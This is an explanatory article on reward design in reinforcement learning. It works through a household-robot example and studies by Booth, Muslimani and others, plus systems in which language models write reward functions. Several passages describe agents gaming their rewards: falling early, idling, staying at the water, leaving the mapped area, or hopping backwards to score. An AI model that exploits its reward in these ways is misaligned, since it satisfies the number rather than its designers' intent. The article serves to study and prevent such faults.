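With a discount factor of 0.9999, the long success ranks just above the early fall, so a small change to any term could reverse their order. At 0.999, falling early is the worst option, but idling outranks even the one-minute success. An engineer who sees the robot standing still might raise the time penalty to get it moving. That would make falling more attractive, and the effect might not appear until someone raised the discount factor.

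With a discount factor of 0.99, a success after one minute, a success after two minutes and a fall after one minute all return about −10, so training gives the robot almost no incentive to choose one over another.

The idling row assumes that the time limit terminates the episode. If the time limit truncates the episode instead, the value of idling at a discount factor of 0.9999 falls from −151 to −500, and idling drops from second place to last.

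### How experts choose the numbers

Few designers seem to do this arithmetic. The food-and-water experiment in Knox's slides comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The 30 participants, including 17 PhD students, came from four US research universities and had experience with reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent and could choose its reward function, learning algorithm and settings. The ten whose agents did best would receive a 10-dollar bonus.

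The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. It had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues tested each submission by calculating the optimal policy, which is possible in such a small task. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behavior when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The reward functions were the same in both cases, but small rewards and penalties had more time to accumulate on the longer walk. The household robot's reward function fails in the same way, ranking trajectories correctly in one-minute tasks but wrongly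 in two-minute tasks.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and so gave these states rewards of 1, the maximum, and −1. The participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Under these rewards, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

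A rough calculation shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the experiment's smaller grid. Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food, it earns only 2.7 points on the walk. It can then eat for about ten steps, earning 10 points, before it gets thirsty and loses 9 points walking back. The 28-step trip averages about 0.13 points per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 points on most steps, and averages at least 0.17 even after accounting for the steps on which the agent is thirsty.

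Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this didn't always help. One expert warned that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. The same expert submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state, and the function failed when the corners were far apart.

Training an agent and watching it is a poor substitute for checking how the reward function ranks trajectories. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked with adjacent corners, 15 had discarded another that performed much better with at least one of three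 standard algorithms. The experiment covers only one task, so the figures may not carry over to robotics, but its reward functions were far simpler than most of those in the driving audit.

### Scoring the agreement with people

A designer who compares many trajectories may want a single number for how well the reward function agrees with people. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which counts pairs of trajectories:

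$$\sigma = \frac{A - D}{\sqrt{(A + D + t_r)(A + D + t_h)}}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $t_r$ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person prefers one trajectory, and $t_h$ is the number with different returns where the person has no preference. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

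Suppose a homeowner ranks the household robot's short success first, then the long success, then idling, and considers both falls equally bad. The five trajectories form ten pairs. The original reward function agrees on seven and disagrees on two, because it puts idling and the early fall above the long success. The last pair is the tie between the two falls, so

$$\sigma = \frac{7 - 2}{\sqrt{9 \times 10}} \approx 0.53.$$

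The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories the designer includes. If the task takes at least two minutes, the short success is impossible. Removing it takes away four easy agreements and lowers the coefficient to $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$. Dividing the per-step penalties by ten then raises it to 0.91, the highest value possible for the remaining trajectories if the two falls have different returns.

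A reward function can also have a high coefficient and still rank an important pair wrongly. Muslimani and colleagues apply the coefficient to Knox's driving example, in which the reward function ranks a policy that crashes one time in ten above a parked car. It ranks the other five pairs correctly, so its coefficient is 0.67, even though the pair it gets wrong matters most for safety. A designer should therefore check which pairs are ranked wrongly as well as the coefficient.

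The trajectories in each pair should start from the same state, because some harmless changes to a reward function shift returns by an amount that depends on the starting state. Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, gives each state a value $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping never changes the order of trajectories that start in the same state, but can change the order of those that start in different states.

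If the episode terminates after $T$ steps, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ also remains, so the designer must set $\Phi$ to zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the shaping adds a reward or penalty for ending the episode there, which could cancel part of a crash penalty.

### Whether the score helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in the same food-and-water task. The participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by preference, then chose between two reward functions at a time. They chose with no further help, with the coefficient alone, and with the coefficient plus a chart showing where the rankings differed.

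Without help, participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they had the coefficient and 95% when they had both the coefficient and the chart. They also reported less mental effort, though two of them found the coefficient alone too condensed. Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by the task's own score, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people do the ranking themselves, or how long that takes them.

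In a second experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners chose their own values for eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each pair, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see each clip's return under the current weights, but only six also saw the coefficient.

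Agents trained with the final weights reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts in the group with the coefficient, compared with 20% in the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Both groups had the returns they needed to find a wrong ranking, which suggests that people benefit from having a program count the disagreements for them. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

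Because this takes so long, Muslimani and colleagues also developed a method that learns the reward function from the comparisons. It replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference between two returns, so a program can improve the weights gradually. If the labels contain no errors and a reward function can satisfy them all, the best solutions rank every labeled pair correctly. The method can't correct the ranking of an early fall if no pair contains one.

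### Reward functions written by language models

Large language models can write a reward function as code from a description of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and reports that most of the functions they write are weighted sums, and that later revisions mainly adjust the weights. These functions can therefore contain the same fault as one written by hand, and the same arithmetic can reveal it.

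The one-time terms are particularly difficult to scale. Eureka, an early system of this kind, adds a success bonus of fixed size to the reward that the language model writes. *Text2Touch* (2025), a project on robot hands that turn objects by touch, found that the scale of the model's own terms varied too widely for a fixed bonus to work. Its robots succeeded only after the language model could also scale the success bonus and the penalty for ending an episode early.

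*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that checks the ranking automatically. CARD trains an agent on the first reward function and stores its successful and failed trajectories. It then tests each revised function on these trajectories and skips training if too few successes rank above the failures. CARD did about as well as or better than expert-written reward functions on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks.

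However, CARD would miss the household robot's preference for falling because it compares average reward per step instead of total return. Without discounting, the two-minute success averages −0.09 points per step and the early fall averages −10.1, so the success appears far better, although its total return is 18 points lower. Averaging divides the fall penalty by episode length, so the earliest falls look the worst even though they avoid the most per-step penalties.

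Sun and colleagues had a good reason to average. In their tasks, success ends the episode, so a failed attempt can collect more reward simply by lasting longer. But the agent optimizes the total, so if a long failure has a higher return than a success, the reward function favors failing, and averaging hides that fault too.

Other systems look for faults after a short training run. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that language models often wrote bonuses an agent could accumulate without finishing the task. Their program warns of this when the average return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. If the average return and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak.

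A robot that falls early to avoid penalties would trigger the second warning, because its return is strongly negative and it never succeeds. A language model might respond by strengthening the per-step terms, including the penalties that led the robot to fall early.

In a grid task with lava, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 64% of the time with the task's own reward and only 38% with a reward function that a language model wrote in one attempt. Up to three rounds of diagnosis and revision raised the 38% to 54%. Results varied widely across the ten runs in each group. As in the earlier lava grid, they don't show why the agents failed.

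Warning the language model about accumulation may achieve much of the same benefit as revision. Wang and colleagues also compared revision with a single attempt whose prompt already included their written checks. In six comparisons across three language models and two tasks, they found no statistically significant advantage for revision after correcting for multiple tests.

No direct test shows how many faults a ranking check prevents. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for iterative reward-design systems, but not CARD's ranking check. CARD did worse than the other systems in that paper, but it also used only about a tenth as much training. The comparison left out a bed-bathing task because its episodes can end early, but it is in tasks like this that accumulated penalties can make a crash attractive.

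### Trajectories that nobody thought of

These checks find a fault only if someone includes a trajectory that reveals it. Suppose the household robot's episode also ends, without a penalty, when it leaves the mapped part of the home. A robot that walks out after five seconds loses only 10 points, so leaving scores higher than every trajectory in the original list. The designer can catch this by listing everything that ends an episode, but other omissions are harder to foresee.

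Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe this as a general problem. Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and it may fail in new ones. The paper proposes that an agent treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted and act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered.

A reward function can fail in situations that look easy, so testing only the ones that look difficult isn't enough. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, a scene that a standard measure had rated as easy. The paper's method chooses the situations most likely to reveal something new about the reward function. In simulated tests, this led to better reward functions than choosing situations at random or by difficulty.

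Trajectories can also come from agents partly trained on several different reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues used such agents because they behave in varied ways. In the food-and-water task, coefficients from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. A home contains far more situations than that task's four-by-four grid, so 12 may not be enough there.

A designer can also try to exploit the reward function deliberately. In a small task, a program can calculate the optimal policy and show what it does, as Booth and colleagues did. In a larger task, the designer can write a simple controller by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for a simulated humanoid and found that the humanoid could score well on walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

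The ranking people want can also be uncertain. Two of the researchers behind that comparison rated videos of trained robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had moved naturally. People can easily agree that a fall is worse than a slow success, but they may disagree about how much jerky movement to accept for a faster success.

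A reward function can also rank every trajectory correctly and still be hard to learn from. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot that pushes an object towards a target. On each step, the robot loses points for the object's distance from the target and gains a bonus for touching the object. If the bonus is 10 points and the distance is less than a meter, moving the object closer barely changes the reward. When all episodes have the same length, trajectories that move the object closer still rank higher, so checking the ranking would reveal no problem. But if reaching the target ends the episode, the robot would earn more by touching the object for as long as possible without moving it to the target.
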